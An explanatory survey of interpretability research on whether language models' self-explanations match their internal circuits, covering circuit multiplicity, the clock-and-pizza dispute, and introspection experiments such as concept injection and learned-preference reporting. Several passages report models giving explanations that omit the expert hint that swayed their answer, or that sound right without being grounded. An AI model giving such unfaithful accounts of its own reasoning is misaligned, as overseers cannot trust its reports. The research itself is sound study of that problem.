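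*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks share a procedure, without specifying the procedure or fitting a map to it. The method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, so the variants keep the same procedure. It then checks whether the internal states of one network's variants resemble those of the other network's variants as closely as they resemble each other. Sun and Toneva tried this on 600 networks that check whether a list contains each of ten numbers exactly once, using six known procedures. Pairs of different sorting-based procedures had an average similarity score of 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting procedure scored 0.01.

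One could in principle build a network that follows the procedure a model describes and compare its internal states with the model's. This comparison still assumes that similar procedures produce states that a linear transformation can match. Sun and Toneva also describe alignment with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for the network to be using it, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several algorithms can fit one network.

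### From a self-explanation to a causal model

Researchers who use alignment maps have to propose an algorithm before they can look for it, and for complicated tasks it is often hard to think of one. A self-explanation supplies a candidate. Suppose a model has to decide whether a price lies between two limits, and explains, "I checked that it wasn't below the lower limit and that it wasn't above the upper one." If P is the price, L the lower limit and U the upper limit, this becomes

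B₁ = 1 if P ≥ L, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if P ≤ U, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ and B₂ are both 1, otherwise 0

The explanation doesn't specify which check came first, so the causal model leaves the order open.

Researchers also need a rival algorithm that gives the same answers. One such algorithm finds the midpoint between the limits and checks whether the price is further from it than the limits are. With limits of $2 and $5, both algorithms answer "no" for a price of $6 and for a price of $1. In the described algorithm, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0 for $6, while B₁ is 0 and B₂ is 1 for $1, so moving B₂ from the $1 run into the $6 run should produce "yes". In the rival, both prices are $2.50 from the midpoint of $3.50, and the limits are $1.50 from it. Because these values are the same in both runs, exchanging any of them would still produce "no".

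The test could then proceed as follows:

1. Write down the causal model, the rival and the swaps on which they disagree.
2. Choose the layer and the position in the text to examine, the kind of alignment map, the number of dimensions it may use, and the score that will count as a pass.
3. Fit the map on one set of questions, then freeze it.
4. Measure interchange intervention accuracy on new questions, including some of a different kind, such as prices in lira if the first set was in dollars.
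5. Repeat the search on an untrained copy of the model, and for the rival procedure.
6. Delete the states that the map identified and check that the trained model gets worse at the task.

A high score in step 4 would be good evidence for the model's explanation if the untrained copy and the rival scored much lower and the deletion harmed performance. If the rival scored just as high, the result would not favour the model's explanation over the rival. A low score would be weaker evidence against the explanation, because the information might be in another layer or need another kind of map.

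Researchers have to make the choices in step 2 before they see the result, because those choices can decide it. Someone who wanted to vindicate the model could make the map more complex until the explanation passed, but by the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues they could make the midpoint procedure pass in the same way. Someone who wanted to refute the model could insist on unrotated units, which would have hidden the algorithm in the trained same-or-different network. Either could also change what the explanation means, for instance by deciding afterwards that "I checked" meant only that the answer depends on both limits.

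Researchers can fix the translation in advance and still let the search learn the angles of a rotation, as long as they limit what it may learn and test the result on questions that weren't used in the search. If they want to try twenty layers, they can choose the best one with one set of questions and confirm it with another.

Few trained networks will agree with a simple algorithm on every swap. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that fits the three-step algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm that included this error would fit better, but they note that the simpler one may explain more, since it lets us say that the network's answer is wrong because it misrepresents this pair. "I checked both limits" could likewise be a fair account of a model that misjudges a few prices, if the failures are rare and the state for the upper limit is wrong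 in just those cases. Failures that followed another pattern, such as a wrong answer whenever the price was far from the midpoint, would suggest that the model was doing something else.

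## Different circuits for the same behaviour

Instead of fitting a described algorithm to a network, researchers can take the shorter route of extracting a circuit, working out what its parts do, and comparing the model's self-explanation with the result. This is a fair test only if they have the right circuit. If the network contains other circuits that produce the behaviour equally well but suggest a different procedure, a mismatch with one of them is weak evidence that the explanation is wrong.

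### Every circuit in a very small network

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but it is possible to do so for a network with a handful of units. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained such networks on logical functions. Their main example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

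The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subgraph on its own and kept those that made no errors. For each of these, they listed the ways of labelling its units as logical operations, such as "and" and "or", that fitted the units' activity. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units where interchange interventions had exactly the predicted effects. They found no unique answer to any of their four questions:

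- The network contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.
- Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average.
- Both candidate algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly.
- Each algorithm passed it in more than one place in the network, with 159 successful placements in all.

The translations were much simpler than the unrestricted maps in the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues. Each only divided the activity of some units into values counted as 0 and values counted as 1. So requiring simple translations does not guarantee a single explanation.

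Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once, though only up to four functions. This gives some hope for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks and may therefore have fewer rival explanations, but that would have to be tested on language models themselves.

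### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consisted of five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model had to continue with the target word. The researchers took the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of them, and extracted three circuits per model in each of these five conditions.

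In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared an average of 36.6 percent of their combined connections, compared with 38.5 percent for two circuits from the same band. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't show that the models copy rare and common words differently. The extraction method removes connections one at a time, and when several routes would work, small differences in the prompts can determine which one remains.

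To find out whether the circuits computed different things, the researchers tested them on words from other bands. Connections that had appeared for only one band improved performance on the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own band. They also ran interchange interventions on the full models, moving the internal state at the last word from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the moved state at least 94 percent of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

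A result like this is weak evidence if the tests could not have detected a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small networks on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule the network had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of these networks, disabling attention heads in the later layers damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, while disabling the MLPs in those layers damaged the memorised answers but not the copying. Circuits for the two rules shared 21 percent of their connections, while circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule shared 79 percent. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore distinguish procedures, at least when they differ as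 much as these two.

How much the 75 circuits have in common depends on how strictly a shared connection is defined. Connections that appeared in all five conditions recovered 71 percent of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 percent in the largest. Those that appeared in at least three conditions did almost as well as the full circuits in every model except the smallest. The shared connections include the heads for both steps of the A B C A B example.

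The scoring method also makes a large difference. Many researchers score a circuit by node, leaving all of a component's outgoing connections intact if any one of them is in the circuit, whereas scoring by edge leaves only the selected connections intact. In the largest model, the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions was 85 percentage points higher when scored by node than by edge. Much of a published circuit's high score may therefore come from connections that are missing from its diagram.

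### Circuits that hardly overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for different circuits, which Bayat Makou and colleagues had not done. They used GPT-2 and the task of naming the person who receives something, as in the Anna and Tom example. After finding one circuit, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each chose the right name every time with the rest of the network's connections set to zero. As the researchers added more circuits, up to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. One circuit had three connections, and for each of them the researchers could find other good circuits that didn't use it.

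Chen and colleagues conclude that no connection is essential and that the model contains many mechanisms that perform the task in parallel. Their evidence is better for the first claim than for the second. When they removed either of the two circuits and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46 percent, roughly what guessing between two names would give. More than 90 percent of the other circuit's connections were still in place, so that circuit could not simply take over. The search could also switch some 32,000 connections on or off, and it favoured combinations that gave the right name in isolation. Such a combination might not do the same job when the rest of the network is active.

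Different circuits sometimes do reflect different computations. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits from variants of the same task and tested each circuit on the other variants. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. Failure in one direction could just mean that one circuit is smaller, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found when circuits for common words did worse on rare words than circuits for rare words did on common ones. Pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's prompts are better evidence of different computations, and these occurred for the name task in all three models tested. A model may therefore have more than one procedure for what researchers regard as one task. If so, a circuit extracted from one kind of sentence is a poor standard for judging the model's reports about another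 kind.

### 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Some demonstrations identify only a group of neurons (here, single numbers inside the MLPs) rather than a complete circuit. In one, the interpretability company Goodfire asked Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. After the researchers removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". This shows that the group affects the answer, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether removing another group would have had the same effect.

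Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied how smaller models answer two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz replaced the activity of twelve selected neurons with their activity on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the model then preferred the answer to the first step, such as Simba. Replacing the activity of twelve random neurons never had this effect. A group of twelve neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

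The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model, and for some other questions a single neuron was enough. Yavuz also looked for pairs of subsets that shared no neurons but could each change the answer, and found them for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

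Disjoint subsets were more common when the model had been less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer led by a small margin, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff for a small margin after seeing some of the data, so this finding is tentative. Simple arithmetic would explain it. Suppose each of twelve neurons reduces the correct answer's lead by one point. If the lead is 3.5 points, any four neurons will overturn it, and the twelve can be divided into three separate groups of four. If the lead is 6.5 points, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases. In Yavuz's data the effects roughly added up, though the combined effect was usually somewhat less than the sum of the separate effects.

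In an earlier experiment in the same study, the usual checks were not enough to show that neurons carry a model's knowledge. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and selected twelve neurons. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27 percent, while setting random neurons to zero changed almost nothing. The effect also held for rephrased questions and for ten new ones. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activity on each question with their activity on other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The neurons were about equally active whatever the question, so although the model needed that activity, there was no sign that it carried information about Paris or any other city.

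On the two-step questions, by contrast, the same test showed that activity from other questions disrupted the answers, so those neurons did depend on the question. But even activity from an unrelated question considerably reduced the correct answer's lead, so part of the effect came from general disruption rather than from information about Simba.

### Right answers and wrong ones

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that circuits may be least useful when the model's answer is wrong, which is when people are especially likely to ask it for an explanation. They tested four circuits for the name task in GPT-2 Small, including the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. For each circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activity and checked whether it chose the same name as the full model. The circuits agreed with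 the model 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the time when it was right, but only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of the time when it was wrong. Choosing between the two names at random would have reproduced half of the errors. The circuits did worse because they usually gave the right name when the model gave the wrong one.

When a model makes an error, it has usually preferred the wrong answer by a small margin, so a slight difference between circuit and model could reverse the result. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that had been equally close. The gap remained for every circuit in the name task, but it shrank or disappeared in some other tasks. In one test on difficult science questions, a circuit from Llama-3.1 reproduced 54.9 percent of the model's errors and 46.7 percent of the comparable correct answers.

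The errors that the 26-head circuit failed to reproduce came largely from parts of the network that it leaves out. The researchers searched for heads to restore at particular positions in the sentence and added 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new prompts, this raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while its agreement with correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. In one example, restoring information about the context changed the circuit's answer from "Sara" to "Courtney", the same mistake the full model had made.

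Suppose the model wrongly answers "Tom" and explains that the rest of the sentence made Tom seem the more likely recipient. No part of the 26-head circuit corresponds to this influence. But the circuit would probably have answered "Anna", so it can't fully explain the model's answer and is a poor standard for judging the model's own explanation.

### The clock and the pizza

The best-known dispute over whether two networks use the same procedure concerns modular addition, in which sums wrap around. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 58 in this way and reported that the networks had learned two different algorithms.

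Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour spans 30 degrees. The clock algorithm adds the angles. For 10 and 3, it adds 300 and 90 degrees to get 390, which is 30 degrees past a full turn, so the answer is 1.

The pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is in the direction of 15 degrees from the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line determines the answer. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

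This leads to different predictions about the score that a network gives each possible answer c when it adds a and b:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers, and both scores are highest for the right answer. The extra factor in the pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are, and is 0 when they are opposite each other. In a network with fixed attention, the scores depended on this distance. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in this network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75 percent. The network got a third of the sums right with one circle and 91 percent right with three circles, each arranging the numbers differently. A network whose attention could vary with the input seemed to follow the clock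 algorithm.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which gives conditions for recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on one circle. Each circle arranges the numbers differently, so a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another, and several circles together leave only the right answer.

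McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. They place the shared procedure at Marr's computational level. It seems to fit better at the algorithmic level, because it specifies how the network reaches the sum. A network that stored all 3,481 sums in a table would compute the same function without narrowing down the possible answers.

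Comparing things at the same grain, as Bechtel and Mundale advise, may not fully settle the disagreement between the two sides, because later work by several of the same researchers suggests that the 2023 account was also partly wrong about the facts. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. If the supposed clock network had added the angles before its MLP, each group of neurons in the MLP should have represented the sums as points on a circle. Instead, the points filled a disc, as midpoints do, in nearly the same pattern as in the pizza network. Activity in the clock network also depended on the distance between the two numbers, which was supposed to distinguish the pizza network. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

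The two networks still differed in how strongly their final scores depended on that distance. But if the clock network had been able to explain itself and had said that it added two angles, researchers would have had good reason to believe it in 2023 and to doubt it two years later. A report that it combined several partial clues about the sum would have been right on either account.

### Multiple realization or redundancy

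Philosophers discussing multiple realization usually have different systems in mind, such as a hungry octopus and a hungry mammal. On Polger and Shapiro's criteria, the systems must also differ in the features that enable them to do the same thing. The 75 circuits do not clearly meet this standard. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits from the same model might differ. The extraction method may be unstable, the model may contain several minimal subgraphs that do the same job, or it may have separate pathways for the task. Their results support the first two and leave the third open.

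Instability is a fact about the method and is not evidence of how the model copies. Several interchangeable subgraphs are a form of redundancy, since the model has more connections than it needs for one procedure. Even separate pathways would not be enough for multiple realization if each stored the previous token and found a match, because they would differ only as two corkscrews of different colours do. Yavuz's disjoint sets of neurons are also a kind of redundancy, because each contributes a share of the same effect. The two-rule networks do use two procedures, but for two different tasks.

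Comparisons between models offer better candidates. Sun and Toneva applied their similarity test to the name task in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. Earlier researchers had also found that the two families use different circuits for this task. If the families also follow different steps, this is multiple realization in the philosophers' sense, but the score alone can't show whether they do, because it doesn't identify the steps. Sun and Toneva also define "the same interpretation" only relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that definitions without one fail. Two networks might then share a procedure at a coarse level and differ at a finer one, as the clock and the pizza were supposed to.

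If the two families follow different steps, the same self-explanation could be true of only one of them. For example, "I carried the one" would be true of models that carry digits but not of models that look up sums. Redundant connections within one model don't affect whether its description of the procedure is true.

### When a circuit counts against a report

Before researchers count a mismatch against a model's self-explanation, they should extract several circuits from prompts like the one the model was explaining, and score each circuit with only its selected connections in place. Each circuit should reproduce the model's actual answer, even if that answer was wrong. Replacing the circuit's activity with activity from other questions should change the answer. If it doesn't, the circuit may consist of parts that are active whatever the question. If the self-explanation conflicts with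 what all the circuits that pass these tests have in common, there is good reason to doubt it.

In the copying task, a model might explain, "I chose this word because it often follows the previous one in English." This explanation conflicts with all 75 circuits, because the words were random and the researchers selected the connections that helped the model use the repeated sequence. The explanation "I found where the sequence had appeared before and repeated the next word" fits the circuits, although they differ in many connections.

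The circuits should be compared by a step or a piece of information they share, since Chen and colleagues' results suggest that there may be no connection common to all of them. Components and neurons are not reliable units for the comparison either. In five models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were similar across examples, but also across unrelated tasks, because they contained largely the same MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. A report that seems to agree with a component circuit is therefore only weakly supported as a description of the task, while one that seems to disagree with a neuron circuit may conflict with it on only one example.

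Sometimes even the shared steps will not be enough to determine whether a report is true. If the XOR network could say, "I checked that at least one input was on and that they weren't both on," its report would fit some of the interpretations that passed the tests and conflict with others. Méloux and colleagues consider accepting any explanation that predicts and controls the network, much as physicists use two formulations of mechanics that describe different quantities but make the same predictions. That may be enough for an engineer, but the report is a claim about which steps the network took, and the tests would not show whether it is true. "My answer depended on both inputs" would be easier to check, because no circuit could compute XOR without using both.

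## Whether a self-report depends on the process it describes

A model's explanation may fit every circuit for the copying task and still not come from what happened inside the model. Many papers describe this way of copying, and a model that learned about it from them could give the same explanation regardless of how it found the word.

Comparing a self-report with a circuit tests whether the report is accurate, but not whether it depends on the process it describes. To test for dependence, researchers have to change the process and see whether the report changes too.

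### Criteria for grounding

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four criteria that a model's description of its own internal state has to meet to count as introspective:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the state influences the description from within, and not through text the model has already produced. A model that keeps mentioning a bridge, and infers from its own sentences that it is preoccupied with bridges, fails this criterion.
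- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before reporting it. Suppose an experimenter stimulates whatever makes a model say "love", and asks what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because that has become the likeliest next word.

A transformer that describes itself as one is accurate, but it may have learned to say so in training, in which case the description isn't grounded, because it doesn't depend on the model's actual architecture.

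Lindsey tested several of Anthropic's Claude models by adding a vector for a concept to their internal activity. For "all caps", the vector was the difference between the activity for a text in capitals and the activity for a control text. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether the model noticed one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and naming the concept about 20 percent of the time at the layer and strength that worked best.

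Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary self-explanation. Lindsey wrote the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply, and in the next turn the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected a vector for bread into the model's internal activity before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the earlier internal activity. In the second case the model's claim depended on that activity but was false, since Lindsey had written the word.

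### Reports that bypass the state

Morris and Plunkett (2025) point out in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that a report can change along with a state without depending on it, because the experimenter's intervention may affect the report in another way. Suppose researchers train a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as risk-seeking. The training may have produced the preference and, separately, a stored belief that the model is risk-seeking. If the preference then disappeared, the model would still describe itself as risk-seeking. Similarly, a hint in a prompt may change a model's answer and also lead the model to mention the hint, without either effect causing the other. So even if a model did credit the expert in Eftekharizadeh's experiment, it might only have reread the question.

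People can do this too. Someone who has read about the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, may guess correctly that she has just used it. Morris and Plunkett would call this introspection only if she noticed herself using it. They think the difference matters in practice because training can't give a model facts about how it will behave in every situation, while a grounded report should stay accurate in new ones.

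*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* argues that Lindsey's injection experiment avoids the problem, because a vector for capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of being injected. A commenter disagreed, comparing the model to a playwright who has bet that she can work the word "aardvark" into her play. When she writes a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he feels anything, she has the patient say yes, because then he can report seeing an aardvark. An injected vector might likewise make a model inclined to talk about a concept, and "Yes, I notice a thought" would be a natural way to bring it up. Lindsey then changed the prompt so that a model that answered "no" could also go on to discuss a concept of its choice, and got similar results. The commenter considered this decent evidence but still wanted more experiments.

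### Whether a simple detector is enough

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that some models can detect injections but question what this shows. Let h be the vector at some layer and ‖h‖ its length, and consider the rule

report "my activations were altered" if ‖h‖ > t

for some threshold t. If injections make the vector longer, the rule reports them accurately. Its report depends on the internal state and doesn't use anything the model has written. But the rule is only a trigger, with no representation of the state as one of the model's own. Singh and colleagues argue that accurate reports can't show whether a model has anything more than this.

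The researchers also tested whether the models' reports depend on injections specifically or on anything unusual. In some trials they injected nothing, but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reported an injection in 10.9 percent of the trials that had one and in 48.5 percent of the trials with the obsessive prompt. It never reported one in trials with neither. When the researchers added "prompt manipulation" as a possible answer, none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish it from an injection. The researchers had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey had used.

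*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* partly answers the objection. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model which one. Three open models named the right position 44, 54 and 66 percent of the time on average, against 10 percent for guessing. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy fell below chance, so the models weren't relying on length alone. The researchers also found one group of attention heads that influenced whether the model reported a change and another that helped select the position. In their view, detecting an anomaly can itself be a form of introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria.

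The dispute over simple detectors matters more for whether models introspect than for whether their self-explanations are evidence. A car's fuel gauge has no concept of fuel, but drivers are right to rely on it because its reading depends on the level in the tank. If the needle also rises whenever the car is on a hill, they should trust it less on hills. Similarly, the result with the obsessive prompts shows that something other than an injection often produces the same report, so it weakens the reports as evidence more than the length rule does.

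### Reporting learned preferences

Users are more likely to ask a model why it preferred one thing to another than to ask about injected vectors. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested models' answers to this kind of question with a version of a method psychologists have used on people choosing homes.

The researchers invented tasks for 100 characters, each of whom chose between things of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the highest weighted sum, as in the traditional model of human choices. The researchers then fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights in the examples.

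The researchers estimated each model's weights from its choices between new options. These estimates correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the characters' weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated 0.54 with the estimated ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense couldn't have helped much, because a character such as Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. When the researchers asked the models without fine-tuning the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those were not in the conversation.

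Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for the models' reports about preferences they already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. The fine-tuning could have given a model a preference for low ceilings and, as a side effect, a disposition to report that preference. This would be causal bypassing, and higher correlations would not rule it out.

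### Two checkpoints that choose almost equally well

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models so that they could look inside. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the ability to report the preferences emerged much later than the ability to act on them:

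| Correlation | Checkpoint 1,000 | Checkpoint 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the choices, with the characters' weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reported weights, with the weights behind the choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The training included no examples of reports. Smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well but not to report accurately. The second correlation was negative in two of them, and Atkinson and colleagues have no explanation for this.

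To find out what had changed between the checkpoints, they removed the adapter layer by layer. The later checkpoint was affected five or six layers earlier than the first, which suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers. They speculate that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the model's existing verbalization mechanisms to use it. An experiment with a 40-layer model supports this: the model could not report its preferences accurately when they trained adapters on all the layers, but did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

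They then tested whether choosing and reporting use the same parts. They trained pairs of smaller adapters on new characters, one on top of each checkpoint, and kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported accurately. For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to the model's choices and how much it contributed to its reports. If a and b are the two lists of contributions, then

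similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions, and close to 0 if the lists are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate group, layer 38 mattered most for both tasks. In the inaccurate group, layer 38 mattered most for reporting but layer 49 for choosing.

As a more direct check, they switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other task. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

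These results are evidence that the accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. If the model had stored a separate description of its preferences, the overlap would probably be smaller. But all the accurate reporters were built on the later checkpoint, and longer training could have increased the overlap for some other reason. The two groups' scores also overlap, so a low score is weak evidence about an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but ungrounded. The setting is also very simple, with five attributes, a linear rule and added weights. Since the model reports in a conversation where it makes no choice, its report could at most be grounded in a lasting preference, not in a particular act of choosing.

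In both studies, the researchers graded a model's report by whether it stated the preference weights that explained the model's choices. The report did not have to mention neurons or layers. "I count noise heavily against a hotel" could be equally true of a model that relies on layer 38 for its choices and one that relies on layer 49, but if Atkinson and colleagues are right, only the first could report this preference. The location of a preference can therefore affect whether a model is able to report it, even though a correct report would not mention the location.

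### Training models to describe their internals

Li and colleagues trained models to answer questions about internal facts, including some at a much lower level. They asked three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates a given direction in the running vector? The answer might be "city names".
- How would the output change if activity from another prompt replaced the activity at a given layer and token?
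- How would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without a hint in the prompt, such as "Hint: A"?

For the last two, the main experiments concerned Qwen3-8B. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right:

| Model giving the explanation | Replaced activity | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain Qwen3-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
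| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Qwen3-8B learned to explain itself better than another model of similar size learned to explain it. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, an advantage a model has in explaining itself because the internals are its own.

Their results for the first question suggest that the advantage comes from similarity between the models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 at describing its own directions, and Qwen3-8B scored 70 at describing the same ones. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64, or 74 if the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' vectors. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77. Singh and colleagues object that such an advantage follows from the architecture, because every model computes with its own kind of vectors and any other model has to translate them.

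These are also self-reports only in a loose sense, since the trained explainer describes a frozen copy of the model it was before training. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, notes that in two of the three tasks the researchers feed the internal state back to the explainer as an input. This is more like reading one's own brain scan than remembering what one thought. Only the task that asks about hints does not use this kind of input.

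Geiping instead trained models to report their own current states. Some of these models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router selects a few of them for each token. A typical question was which expert in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". One model has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess would be right 1 time in 256, but Geiping found that models could learn to answer such questions.

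A report like this is about the implementation. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) remarks that an efficient shortcut for reading one neuron's value would not intuitively count as introspection, plausibly because the state is too low-level. Such a report also wouldn't help a user who wants to know why the model recommended a film. The question about hints is more useful for judging self-explanations, because a person could cite a hint as a reason.

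### Looking for the expert's opinion inside the model

The explanations rarely credited the expert whose opinion had changed the models' answers. To check this, Eftekharizadeh searched all 8,464 explanations and found only eight mentions that the automatic count had missed. A 48-token limit cut off seven of them just before the word for the expert, so longer explanations might have contained a few more.

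A second possible problem is that the prompt always gave (X) as the model's answer, even when the model had resisted the expert and chosen something else, so some explanations defended an answer the model had not given. But when the three models in the main analysis had followed the expert, their explanations credited the expert only 0.5 to 3.1 percent of the time.

A model might still use the expert's sentence in producing an explanation that doesn't mention it. Eftekharizadeh looked for three kinds of internal evidence of such use, each with a control that tested whether the result depended on which option the expert had named.

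The first kind was attribution, which tests whether a few components account for most of the sentence's effect on the explanation. Some components matter for producing any fluent text, so Eftekharizadeh required the top components to recover at least twice as much of the effect as random components of the same kind from the same layers. The top components recovered 1.85 times as much, and the effect was also too small relative to its variation across cases.

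For the second, Eftekharizadeh copied internal activity from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the model's predictions for the next word of the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale. But copying activity from a run in which the expert had named a different wrong option shifted them by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting outside activity, whatever it contained.

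The third was a direction in the model's activity that encoded which option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh could recover this information almost perfectly in all three models, but information can be present without being used. The next step was therefore to erase the direction, or to replace its value with the one it has when the expert names another option, and to measure

effect = shift in the next-word predictions ÷ shift when the expert's sentence itself changes

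counting only movement in the direction of the predictions for the changed sentence. An effect of 1 would mean that the intervention did as much as rewriting the sentence.

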